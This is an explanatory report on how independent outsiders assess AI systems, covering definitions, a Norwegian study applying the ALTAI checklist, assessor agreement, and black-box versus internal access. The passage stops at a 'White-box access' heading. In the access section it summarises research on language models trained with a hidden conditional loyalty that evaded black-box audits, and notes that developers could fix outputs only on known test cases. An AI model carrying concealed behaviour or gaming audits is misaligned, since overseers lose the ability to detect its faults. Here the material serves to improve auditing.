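# Assessing AI systems from outside: the access, skills and time an independent assessor needs

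## What does it mean to assess an AI system from outside?

Third-party assessment of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is an evaluation by people outside the organisations that build, sell or run it. The assessor, who may be a university researcher, a specialist firm or a journalist, judges whether the system works as claimed and what risks it carries. The system may be ordinary software, such as an online shop's product recommender, or one of the most advanced general-purpose models. In both cases, the people whose work is being assessed hold most of the evidence.

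In a typical case, a public agency with more than 1,000 employees was testing an AI system to improve how it allocates housing assistance. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tried out a new assessment method on it in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*. To judge whether such a tool is safe and fair, an outsider has to find out how its makers built it, how well it performs and what staff do with its output. The researchers interviewed seven people for one to two hours each: three who had designed, developed and deployed the tool, one leader and three end-users. One limitation they list is that they did not collect the data behind the tool, its performance results or its documentation. Interviews like these can reveal a good deal about how a project ran, but they cannot establish whether the tool allocates housing help more fairly than the old process did. Even inside the agency,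 one end-user wanted concrete information about the model's effects and had no way of getting it.

### Who counts as an outsider

Conformity assessment, the long-established practice of checking products against requirements, classifies assessors by their relation to the sale. According to *Conformity Assessment Basics*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the first party is generally the supplier, the second party is the purchaser or user, and a third party is an independent body with no interest in the dealings between those two. Government is a separate category because it regulates. If a software company had sold the housing tool to the agency, the company's own tests would be first-party assessment, the agency's checks on its purchase would be second-party assessment, and the university team would be the third party.

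Writers on AI define "third party" differently. For Kim and colleagues, it is anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which, read literally, would include a colleague from another department. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is much stricter. It calls an independent party hired by the organisation an "external" auditor and reserves "third-party" for people the organisation did not hire, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies behind the most capable models, counts paid auditors as third parties but would require them to disclose their financial relationships. The broad usage is more practical because professional assessment firms depend on fees. But "third-party" alone then doesn't guarantee independence, so assessors who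 use the term should also say who paid them.

The main argument for bringing in outsiders is credibility. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) notes that internal audits are useful for improving a product, but that outside stakeholders and the public do not see them as independent. Brundage and colleagues observe that a company's own statements may lack credibility even when they rest on deep access, while outsiders free of conflicts of interest often lack the access they need to judge risk.

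An assessor may have to deal with more than one organisation. The developer built the AI system or the model inside it; the deployer puts the system to use. The EU's AI Act, as shown on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, likewise defines a deployer as a body using an AI system under its authority. The Act's term "provider" is somewhat wider than "developer", because it also covers a firm that has someone else develop a system and then markets it under its own name. At the housing agency, the same people filled both roles. A Norwegian resale platform, by contrast, had bought its product recommender ready-made, and Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud, in *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, found that the platform's senior staff could not answer several questions about how the recommender worked internally. An assessor who has the deployer's full cooperation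 may therefore still need information from the developer.

### Testing, audit and assurance

Testing, the narrowest of these activities, means running the system on chosen inputs and measuring the outputs. The international vocabulary for conformity assessment, which NIST reproduces, lists testing, inspection, verification and certification as separate activities, so a test result is usually only part of an assessment.

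Brundage and colleagues build their definitions of "audit" and "assurance" on two basic operations, verification and evaluation. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power used to train a model. Evaluation measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that operates it. Any activity that involves either is an assessment. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technologies and claims to establish that they are accurate or meet a standard. An audit produces assurance, meaning justified confidence, which can be high or low.

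Kim and colleagues reverse this relation and treat the audit as one part of assurance. They borrow from business accounting, where an audit checks the records and assurance also examines the processes that produced them. In their account, an AI audit looks mainly at outcomes, usually takes place after deployment, and tends to be punitive. Assurance covers process as well as outcomes, can begin while the system is still an idea, and aims at improvement. They acknowledge that other researchers call much the same thing an audit. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) is closer to Kim's usage. It treats assurance as all the work of measuring, evaluating and communicating trustworthiness, and auditing as one specialism within it.

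Knowing what an assessor did matters much more than settling which term to use for it. When a buyer hears that a system "passed an audit", the audit may have been a week of automated tests or months spent with a company's records and staff.

### The model and the system around it

Assessors also need to agree on what they are assessing. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between "AI model" and "AI system" ambiguous across them. The review found 83 definitions of "AI system" and 43 of "AI model". For today's neural networks, the paper proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system is the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. A recital of the EU AI Act, as given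 in *AI Act Documents*, similarly states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own".

In a deployed product, those further components can include a store of documents from which the model retrieves facts, filters on inputs and outputs, standing instructions, and tools that let the software take actions. An assessor also has to consider factors outside the software. The housing tool's effect on applicants also depends on the data the agency feeds it and on whether staff follow, adjust or ignore its suggestions.

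Risks change as these layers accumulate. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, gives the example of a model that makes things up. The result may be a false claim about history in a general-purpose model, an invented refund policy in a customer-service chatbot, or a wrong refund in a system with authority to act. High scores on standard question sets do not rule out any of these.

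An AI system can perform much better when tested alone than when people use it. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten scenarios in which a person at home must work out what might be wrong and whether to seek care. When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to three large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots), the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers also recruited 1,298 members of the British public, some of whom worked through the scenarios with the same models. These participants named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. A control group, using whatever they would normally use at home, named one more often.

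The transcripts help explain the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, users often left it out of their final answer. The usual substitutes for a human trial would not have predicted these results well. Scores on medical exam questions were largely uncorrelated with the results from real users, and simulated patients predicted them only weakly. The three models date from 2024 and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so the size of the gap may well have changed. The comparison is still useful because the models and scenarios stayed the same and only the presence of a user differed.

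Assessing a system in use can also mean following what happens to people afterwards. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a randomised trial in 16 Kenyan facilities, where some clinical officers had help from an LLM within the electronic medical record and others did not. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the assisted group and 2.0% in the other, and the difference was not statistically significant before or after adjustment. The trial found no safety problem and suggested that any benefit was probably modest, conclusions that an exam score could not have supported.

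Sometimes the fault lies entirely outside the model. The other system that Kim and colleagues examined was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which never deployed it. The tool's makers had not properly consulted the staff it was supposed to support, and one of its designers described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

The inference fails in the other direction too. A system may behave well in tests because a filter catches what the model would otherwise produce, and the same model may not behave well behind a weaker filter. This is why Brundage and colleagues say an assessor may need to see versions of the model with minimal safeguards. Regulators have faced the same difficulty. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train the underlying model, and lifted the ban once OpenAI added disclosures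 to the service. Sun and colleagues point out that the data may have remained embedded in the model, where disclosures could not remove it. In a Chinese case over an application called AlienChat, a court blamed the application's developers for obscene output because components they had added around the model had elicited it.

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the general mistake of drawing a conclusion about the whole from a partial or simplified unit of analysis. They were writing about AI companies, but the term fits the housing agency equally well.

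### Tools for assessment

An assessment tool here means a questionnaire, checklist or scoring sheet that leads someone through the judgement step by step. Checklists are the simplest kind. The best-known European one is ALTAI, a voluntary list of questions on seven requirements for trustworthy AI. An impact assessment is more open. An organisation writes down, ideally before launch, whom a system could affect, how, and what it will do about it. A scoring matrix describes several levels of practice for each topic, and the assessor chooses the one that fits.

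Kim and colleagues' matrix has four levels, from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and the assessor scores the process and its outcome separately. For example, when judging whether a system suits an organisation's existing work, the assessor gives the lowest process score if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the lowest outcome score if the old way of working is better than the AI system on every relevant count.

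That matrix is unusual because its makers designed it for outsiders. Kim and colleagues found that the main standards and guidance on AI risk, and the published forms of impact assessment, mainly help organisations govern their own systems. ALTAI is also a self-assessment, as is the maturity model that MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, published in 2023 (*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods*, 2025). *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), a survey of audit tools, found few references on what external assessors need from such tools.

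The team that ran the tests can easily answer a question such as "have you tested the system for bias?" An outsider can only repeat the team's answer or ask for the results, and there is no particular reason for a self-assessment form to require them. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier research which found that about two-thirds of tools for responsible AI came with no evidence that they were usable or effective.

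### What makes an assessment accurate

For most questions about an AI system, assessors have no better measurement to check their findings against. An accurate assessment therefore has to meet a more modest standard: its findings rest on evidence, competent assessors who see the same evidence reach similar conclusions, and the assessor states what they could not judge.

An assessor needs more evidence than a developer's answers in an interview. If a developer says that the housing tool treats applicants of different backgrounds alike, an assessor can record the statement, read the developer's test results, or run their own test. All three may produce the same sentence in a report, but they deserve very different amounts of trust.

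Agreement among assessors, or inter-rater reliability, is a useful check, but assessors who all lack the same documents can agree and still be wrong. Disagreement is often more informative. Tokas and colleagues obtained four independent assessments of the Norwegian recommender, found low agreement, and traced such variation to two sources. One is unequal information, and better documentation can reduce the variation it causes. The other is value judgements, such as how much unfairness is tolerable, on which assessors may differ even when they have all the facts. An accurate assessment does not have to remove disagreement about values, but it should make those values explicit.

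Many assessment tools make it difficult for assessors to state what they could not judge. The online version of ALTAI has no "don't know" option, so the assessors in the Norwegian study had to guess. By contrast, the lowest of the four overall grades used by Kim and colleagues is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which makes a lack of evidence a separate result from a finding that the system is bad.

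### What an assessor needs

Whether an outsider can meet that standard depends largely on four things. The first is access to the system itself, which ranges from black-box access, where the assessor can only send inputs and see outputs, to white-box access to the model's full internal workings. The second is access to records of the system's design, data, tests and incidents, to the developers who can explain them, and to the experienced or senior staff who use the system and know which decisions it informs.

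Skills are the third need, and no single profession supplies them. The UK government lists machine learning, law, governance and standards among the likely requirements, but acknowledges that the right combination is still unclear. Singapore AISI adds experts in the field where the system operates. A British consortium has taken on the unfinished work of writing a skills framework and mapping the information assessors need from their clients, according to a June announcement from the technology trade association techUK, *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026).

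Finally, an assessor needs time. Reaching greater confidence takes longer because the assessor takes less on trust and checks more directly. Meanwhile, developers update models, deployers change settings, and users find new uses. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion that was correct when it was reached can mislead within days or weeks, and they recommend that every audit report state the conditions under which its findings hold.

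## What happens when outsiders complete an assessment without the system's documents?

Tokas and two colleagues at SINTEF, a Norwegian research institute, tested whether ALTAI, the European checklist for trustworthy AI, works for a product that an organisation has bought rather than built. They assessed the product recommender on a Norwegian resale platform. Each researcher completed the checklist alone, without the supplier's technical documents, and the platform completed it separately. The four results differed widely, and on one requirement they covered the whole scale.

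### ALTAI's seven requirements

ALTAI is the work of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, 52 people from universities, industry and civil society whom the European Commission appointed in 2018. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) groups its questions under seven requirements:

- Human agency and oversight: whether people know they are dealing with an AI system, and can supervise and stop it.
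- Technical robustness and safety: attacks, faults, accuracy and fall-back plans.
- Privacy and data governance: how the organisation handles personal and other data.
- Transparency: whether the organisation can trace an output back to the data and model behind it, explain it to users, and tell them about the system's limits.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: bias, accessibility and consultation with the people affected.
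- Societal and environmental well-being: energy use, effects on jobs and effects on democracy.
- Accountability: whether independent parties can audit the system, and how the organisation manages risks and provides redress.

Most of the questions are about an organisation's own conduct, such as whether it has "red-teamed" the system (staged attacks on it to find weaknesses) or can trace which data led to a particular recommendation. A shop that bought the system may not know the answers, though the team that built it should. The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *How to complete ALTAI* recommends a mixed team that includes the system's designers and developers, and advises anyone who cannot answer a question to seek outside counsel. Outside counsel can explain a question but cannot supply test results that only the supplier holds.

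The scores are the assessors' own ratings. Rajamäki, Gioulekas and colleagues (2023), in *ALTAI Tool for Assessing AI-Based Technologies*, describe a five-point scale at the end of each section, running from 0 ("non-existing") through 3 ("adequate") to 4 ("fully adequate"). The online tool then draws a radar chart with one spoke for each requirement and generates a list of recommendations. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham (2023), in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence*, point out that the tool does not show users how much each question contributes to the final scores.

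### Four assessments of one recommender

To decide what to assess, the researchers first mapped a buyer's path through the platform, from searching for an item to receiving the parcel, and identified where AI affected it. They limited the assessment to the recommender, which personalises suggestions using people's browsing, past purchases and demographic characteristics. They left out the AI that the platform uses for search and for helping sellers write listings.

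The assessors had very little technical evidence about the system. They lacked a complete description of the architecture, any documentation of the model or its training data, performance evaluations, bias analyses, security test results and detailed governance records. They relied on information from the platform and their own inspection of the service. They chose not to ask for the supplier's proprietary documents because they wanted to try ALTAI under the conditions a typical buyer faces, so the study cannot show whether the supplier would have shared them.

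The three analysts had backgrounds in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection. They reviewed ALTAI together, then held a calibration round to help them interpret its questions consistently. In this round, each independently assessed the recommender on human agency and oversight only, noting ambiguous questions and missing information, and the three discussed their notes afterwards. Each then completed all seven sections alone. A senior manager and a senior technical employee at the platform produced the fourth assessment together.

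| Assessor | Higher scores | Lower scores |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst 1 | Privacy moderate | Transparency 0; fairness 0; the rest low to middling |
| Analyst 2 | Most requirements around 3 | Technical robustness about 1.5 |
| Analyst 3 | Societal well-being 3.5 to 4; transparency and accountability about 3 | Fairness below 1 |
| Deployer | Privacy and transparency about 4 | The other five, 1 to 1.5 |

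The scores differed most on transparency, which Analyst 1 rated zero ("non-existing" on ALTAI's scale) and the deployer rated 4 ("fully adequate"). Tokas and colleagues attribute the gap to the assessors' different roles and access to information, which is plausible, since the platform's staff know what they tell their customers. But the staff did not fully understand the recommender's internal workings, so a top mark is hard to justify on a requirement that includes tracing recommendations back to a model. Self-interest might explain some of the gap, though the deployer gave its own product poor marks on five of the seven requirements.

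All four assessments gave technical robustness and safety a low score. The analysts had seen no security tests or performance evaluations, so these scores don't establish that the recommender is fragile. The analysts may have agreed only because they lacked the same evidence. The checklist itself may also lower this score. When Rajamäki and colleagues applied ALTAI to three pilot projects in healthcare for older people, technical robustness again scored lowest overall and transparency highest. Robustness is also the section with the most questions, as Radclyffe and colleagues note, so an assessor has more chances to find something missing. Neither study tested whether the checklist lowers the score.

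### How gaps in knowledge became guesses

The online tool has no "don't know" answer, so assessors have to guess. It also gives them little room to mark a question as irrelevant or to record an assumption.

Suppose two analysts must answer whether there are processes for testing the system for bias, but neither has seen a test report. One might answer "no" because a claim without evidence earns no credit. The other might answer "yes" because a commercial supplier has probably done some testing. Both answers are defensible, but they are guesses, and a reader of the finished chart cannot distinguish them from answers that someone checked. Tokas and colleagues found this problem in their own results. They write that Analyst 1's low scores suggest either great uncertainty or a poor opinion of the recommender's trustworthiness, which would mean very different things to a deployer.

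Guesses can also affect the tool's advice, because the tool bases its recommendations on the answers. It does not show which answers triggered which recommendation, so the deployer cannot tell whether a piece of advice responds to a known weakness or to a gap in someone's knowledge. Some of the advice also suited a different kind of organisation. In the platform's assessment, the tool recommended securing the system against attack throughout its lifecycle, much of which only the supplier could do. It also recommended a "stop button", which makes sense for an autonomous machine but is hard to interpret for an online shop.

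Tokas and colleagues propose that assessors state how confident they are in each answer, and that the tool carry that uncertainty through to its recommendations. A simpler first step would be to let assessors leave a question unscored and say why.

### Three causes of disagreement

Tokas and colleagues identify missing information as the first cause. A recommender can favour items that are already popular, reinforce its own earlier suggestions, or treat people differently because of their demographics. Without the training data or evaluation results, the analysts could consider these risks only by looking at the service's behaviour and the controls around it. They filled the remaining gaps with assumptions, which varied with their expertise.

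Several questions were also so general that the analysts found them difficult to interpret, and the same questions go to software architects, product owners and experts in the field of use, who know different things. The questions remained ambiguous even though the High-Level Expert Group on AI had revised its list after a pilot. According to the group's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the website that hosts the tool, the revision was meant to make the questions more intuitive and to limit adjectives that are open to interpretation.

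The remaining cause is value judgement, which matters more for some requirements than others. With adequate documents, an assessor can in principle verify most answers about robustness. To assess fairness and societal well-being, the assessor must take a view on what is acceptable. Privacy falls in between, because the assessor can check legal requirements but must judge whether a use of data is proportionate.

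Tokas and colleagues set out to test feasibility, and their study cannot measure how much each cause contributed. All three analysts lacked the same documents and answered the same questions about the same product, so comparing their answers cannot separate the causes. Comparing the analysts with the deployer's staff does not isolate a cause either, because the two groups differed in knowledge, role and interests. Researchers could measure the effect of documents by giving them to only some assessors, or by asking the same people to score the system again after reading them. They could measure the effect of ambiguity by rewording the questions and keeping the evidence the same.

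With better access, an assessor could read a security test report, which would largely settle whether testing took place and what it found. An analysis of recommendations by age or sex would show whether the groups receive different suggestions, though people could still disagree about whether a difference is unfair. Documents can also make some vague questions easier to answer by helping the assessor understand the system, but clearer questions and training would probably help more.

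### Do assessors agree when they read the same documents?

Other studies come closer to separating these causes by measuring inter-rater reliability. The simplest measure is the percentage of identical answers, but it can overstate reliability when assessors give one particular answer nearly every time. Researchers therefore use coefficients that correct for agreement by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

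Correcting for chance agreement can make a large difference. In *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026), five specialists in AI ethics checked 15 facts that a software tool had extracted from the documentation of two systems. They answered that the facts were right in 62 of 72 cases, but Krippendorff's alpha, a common measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only −0.03. When almost all answers are yes, much of the agreement is expected by chance, and the few dissenting answers followed no shared pattern.

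Assessors can disagree even when they all have the same documents. In *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025), six people with legal training judged whether fictional high-risk AI systems complied with particular articles of the EU AI Act. A language model wrote 120 excerpts of technical documentation, and three of the six scored each excerpt from 1 to 5 for the probability of compliance. Agreement between assessors, measured by alpha, was 0.651, which Marino and colleagues call moderate and too low for strong conclusions. In the worst case, three assessors gave the same excerpt about a credit-scoring system scores of 1, 5 and 5.

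Much of the variation came from two assessors, one who tended to score low and one who tended to score high. Without them, alpha would have been 0.786. Everyone had the same excerpt, so unequal access to the supplier's information cannot explain the spread, although the assessors could consult outside sources and might have overlooked different details. Differences in strictness and interpretation appear to explain much of it. The Norwegian analysts would therefore probably have disagreed somewhat even with a full set of documents.

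Shared documents may also omit a fact that the assessment depends on. The five specialists in AI ethics judged each system's risk level under the EU AI Act. All of them classed a tool for ranking job applicants as high-risk. For a tool that analyses medical scans, three said high-risk, one said prohibited and one could not tell. Unlike the Norwegian analysts, the specialist who could not tell was able to say so. Two of the five commented that the documentation did not support the rule that the classification depended on. The extraction tool had looked for 44 facts about each system and left 38 unknown for one and 39 for the other.

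The quality of the evidence also affects how closely assessors agree. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) reports that two assessors who scored 30 security safeguards from 0 to 3 gave identical scores 60% of the time and came within one level of each other 96.7% of the time. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.58 or 0.73 depending on the weighting. Their disagreements were concentrated where a document described a safeguard but offered nothing to inspect. For example, if a project said that it scans its software for vulnerabilities but gave no sign that the scan runs automatically before each release, one assessor might accept the description while the other could want proof.

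Training can reduce differences in interpretation. Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023), in *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, asked six people to apply a medical research checklist to 42 published studies of models that predict skin cancer. The raters were judging research papers, not deployed AI systems, but their task was similar. They answered guiding questions, to which they could reply "no information", and then gave each study an overall rating. They assessed 20 studies using only the published instructions. They then went through every item in two training sessions, discussed their disagreements in two four-hour meetings, and wrote decision rules before assessing the other 22.

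Agreement on the overall rating, measured by the AC1 coefficient, rose from 0.071 to about 0.48, but agreement barely changed in two of the four areas that the checklist covers. Some of the gain may have come from practice, since the same people did both rounds. Still, the result suggests that the Norwegian calibration round, which covered only one of seven requirements, was too limited to align the analysts' judgements. Kaiser and colleagues caution that discussion can give a group a shared standard without making that standard correct, and that another group might train itself to a different one.

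The law's definitions also cause problems. *Self-Service or Not?* (2026), a study of how practitioners classify AI systems under the EU AI Act, found that they had significant difficulty interpreting the law, particularly if they were not experts, and called for clearer explanations of legal terms. The coefficients in these studies are not directly comparable because the tasks, scales and formulas differ, but the findings make it unlikely that a supplier's documents alone would have brought the four Norwegian assessments into agreement.

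### An earlier exercise with one paragraph of information

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (Johnson and Heidari, 2023) provides earlier evidence of how people fill gaps when a form requires answers. The study involved 38 students on a university course about the social and ethical implications of AI. In one 80-minute online class, teams of three or four played the parts of a machine learning scientist, a product manager and a representative of users. Each team completed one of three existing impact assessment forms, from the US Chief Information Officers Council, the Canadian Treasury Board or Microsoft. Half the teams assessed an imaginary video chatbot that could serve any purpose, and the other half assessed a version that would conduct first interviews with job applicants.

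The students received one paragraph about their system. It described the company, the chatbot and what a user would see, but not the training data or the model's architecture. Johnson and Heidari chose this level of detail to match what a company would know while a product was still an idea. In the students' scenario, the system's documents did not exist yet, whereas the Norwegian supplier may well have had some for its own system.

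Many students said the paragraph was not enough. One student on a team using the US form wrote that "we made a lot of assumptions about use cases and the development process". Another objected that the Microsoft form allowed only one answer on matters such as the role of humans, when several might apply to the product. Assumptions like these could have practical consequences on the Canadian form, which turns answers into a score and uses it to assign the system one of four impact levels. The level determines the safeguards that a Canadian government body must adopt. Some students who used this form did not understand how the score was calculated.

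The exercise still influenced the students' thinking. Half of them changed their minds about which value was most urgent for their product, and 15 of the 19 who changed their rating of concern about generative AI became more concerned. Some raised problems that nobody had listed beforehand, such as job losses among people who would never use the product.

The choice of form affected which risks students noticed. Stereotyping became a leading concern for five students, all of whom used the Microsoft form. Several students with the US form worried about children, and it was the only form with a question about people under 18. Two careful teams could therefore assess the same product and report different risks because their forms contained different questions.

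Johnson and Heidari did not measure agreement between teams or test for statistical significance, and students cannot represent experienced practitioners. The study supports the claim that assessors with little information fill forms with assumptions, but it does not show how much those assumptions distort the results.

### The value of an incomplete assessment

Tokas and colleagues conclude that ALTAI is useful for guiding discussion but unsuitable for measurement. Going through the questions gave people from different disciplines a common understanding of the requirements and revealed concerns about the recommender. Comparing the charts showed where the assessors disagreed or lacked information. The exercise could be a worthwhile start for a deployer that has never asked its supplier about bias or security.

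Others have been more confident about the scores. Radclyffe and colleagues listed ALTAI's ability to turn a governance review into a number as one of its strengths, although they also criticised self-assessment for letting organisations judge their own work. The Norwegian results cast doubt on that strength, at least where assessors lack documents, because the number depended heavily on who completed the form. Participants in the healthcare pilots called the tool reliable and easy to use, but a single leader completed the checklist for each pilot, so Rajamäki and colleagues had no independent assessments to compare.

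Assessors with good access can give much more specific answers to ALTAI's questions. In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied the list to a prototype that brakes a car automatically for pedestrians. They had the system's documentation and took part in workshops within the development project, so they could state, for example, that the system brakes without asking the driver, and explain how it rejects camera images unlike those in its training data. They still set aside several questions about human interaction as irrelevant, and found that a parts supplier could not deal with the larger questions about society on its own. Because they refined one shared assessment in stages, we can't tell from their work whether separate assessors with full documents would have agreed.

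The Norwegian deployer said the analysis was "very little useful" for evaluating the recommender's quality or functionality, because the questions seemed aimed at companies that develop their own algorithms. It did consider the checklist thorough.

The evidence from Norway is also narrow, covering one product, one checklist and four assessments. The three outside assessors wrote the paper, so they knew what they were investigating when they chose their scores. They inferred low reliability from the spread of the charts without calculating a coefficient. They make no claim about whether the recommender is trustworthy or how ALTAI would perform with full documentation, and they warn against applying the scores or specific concerns to critical fields such as energy, banking or health. They do expect what they learned about the process to carry over, including which information and expertise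 an assessment requires. An assessor in the same position could record every question that nobody could answer and give the deployer the list to take to its supplier.

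## How much does an assessor learn from testing the system, with and without access to its internals?

The Norwegian analysts could inspect the recommender only by using the shop. An assessor with more time could send such a system thousands of chosen inputs and analyse the outputs. A cooperative developer could also let the assessor look inside the model. Experiments with planted flaws suggest that outside testing can be enough to find flaws in a small model that turns a few facts into a prediction. It is much worse at finding rare failures and behaviour that a language model has learned to conceal. Access to internals helps with some of these problems, but assessors who had it have still reached wrong conclusions.

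### Black-box access

Black-box testing shows what a system does in the cases the assessor thought to try. For example, an assessor could check a tool that scores job applicants by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age and comparing the scores.

For some systems, testing without access to the internals works very well. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries*, trained eight models on records from a large stroke trial. Each used 25 facts about a patient to predict either death or a combined outcome of death or dependency within six months. The researchers then made 24 copies with one planted flaw each. A flawed copy underestimated the risk for one group of patients, reversed the effect of a known risk factor, or made the predicted risk jump at an arbitrary point, such as a particular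 age. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra assessed all 32 models without knowing which had flaws, and could only request predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs, and a typical run took 16 minutes. Letting it load the weights of two of the models barely improved the accuracy of its descriptions of them.

The prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for, which made the task easier, and a script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. GPT-6 Astra also reported many other problems. Of the 1,089 reports that a program could check, 60% failed, mostly because the effect was real but small. Another check found that 15% of the reports described problems that left no trace in the model. An assessor who uses AI this way still has to verify each finding, but can do so with further queries alone.

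A chatbot accepts far more possible inputs than a stroke model, and it usually has filters and standing instructions around it. An assessor who gets a refusal from the public product cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or a filter blocked the answer. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways developers can make black-box testing more informative without revealing any internals. They can switch off the filters, provide versions of the model saved during training or one that wasn't trained to refuse harmful requests, or show the assessor the model's written reasoning.

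### What a clean test result proves

Suppose an assessor sends *n* independent queries and sees no failure. If the system fails on a proportion *p* of such queries, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

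| Queries without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

An assessor who runs 3,000 queries without seeing a failure still cannot rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, which would mean 1,000 failures a day in a service with a million daily uses. The true rate may be far lower, or zero. A rate of 1 in 1,000 may be tolerable if a failure means an irrelevant product suggestion, but unacceptable if it means dangerous medical advice.

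The calculation also assumes that the test queries are a random sample of real use and that the assessor recognises every failure. Neither assumption is likely to be quite true. Assessors write queries about the problems they have in mind, but the public will also use the system in ways they did not imagine. If a fault appears only in a situation missing from the tests, more queries of the same kind will not reveal it.

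*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes an extreme example, in which researchers trained language models to favour a particular party under certain conditions, then tried five standard black-box techniques. None detected the loyalty, even when the assessor knew the conditions that triggered it. Detection rose modestly once the assessor also knew whom the model favoured, which a real assessor would rarely know in advance.

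When the question concerns an average, more queries help an assessor more than access to internals does. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers and measured how accurately an automated assessor could estimate the gap between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, if the program analysing the answers was large enough. Access to internals reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. The gap is a property of the outputs, so an assessor who wants to know whether a housing tool scores two groups differently on average probably needs a large, representative set of cases more than the model's weights.

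### The argument that outputs are not enough

The debate over whether black-box testing is good enough largely goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). At the time, the known outside audits of leading proprietary models were voluntary and relied mainly on queries. Google had told the European Union in 2021, while lobbying on the AI Act, that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues called this claim unsubstantiated.

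Their central argument is that queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee its absence without further assumptions. The findings also depend on which inputs the assessor chose. A system might pass a statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test cases can correct the outputs on those cases without fixing the fault. Asking a language model to explain its decision does not solve this, because the explanation may not match how it reached the answer. When a query does expose a fault, the output reveals little about the cause, so the developer may repair only the symptom.

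*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* takes a more favourable view of black-box access and calls it the necessary minimum for an informative audit. The same method works on any kind of model, it exposes less of the developer's intellectual property, and the results come from the system's actual behaviour. Both papers treat queries as necessary, and in practice they disagree about which assessments need something more.

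Casper and colleagues reviewed existing techniques and did not run a controlled comparison. They acknowledged that interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, was imperfect, and that nobody had worked out how to analyse large models thoroughly. Experiments were still needed to find out whether deeper access would lead assessors to more correct conclusions.

### Grey-box access

One common form of grey-box access lets the assessor see the model's output probabilities. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, calculating a probability for every possible next piece before choosing one. Suppose a model would give a dangerous answer to a particular yes-or-no question once in a thousand attempts. An assessor who sees only the outputs would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer, but one who also sees the probabilities would find the 0.1%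 chance in a single attempt. The probabilities show how likely the model is to fail on that question, but not which other questions to ask.

An assessor who is allowed to train the model further on chosen data can also learn what it could do if someone modified it, and whether it has abilities it doesn't normally show. Developers try to train harmful abilities out of their models, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which such abilities returned after a small amount of further training, so a test of the finished product may miss them. This matters most when customers can download or retrain the model. The assessor sees only that the model's behaviour changed, though, and still has to work out why.

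The term "grey-box" is used for quite different kinds of access. Charnock and colleagues count further training of the model as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues mainly treat it as white-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an incident, uses the term for what a typical deployer holds: usage logs, standing instructions and records of the actions an AI agent took. An assessor of the housing tool might get all of these from the agency and still see nothing of the model. Assessment reports should therefore list what the assessor could do as well as name the level of access.

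### White-box access

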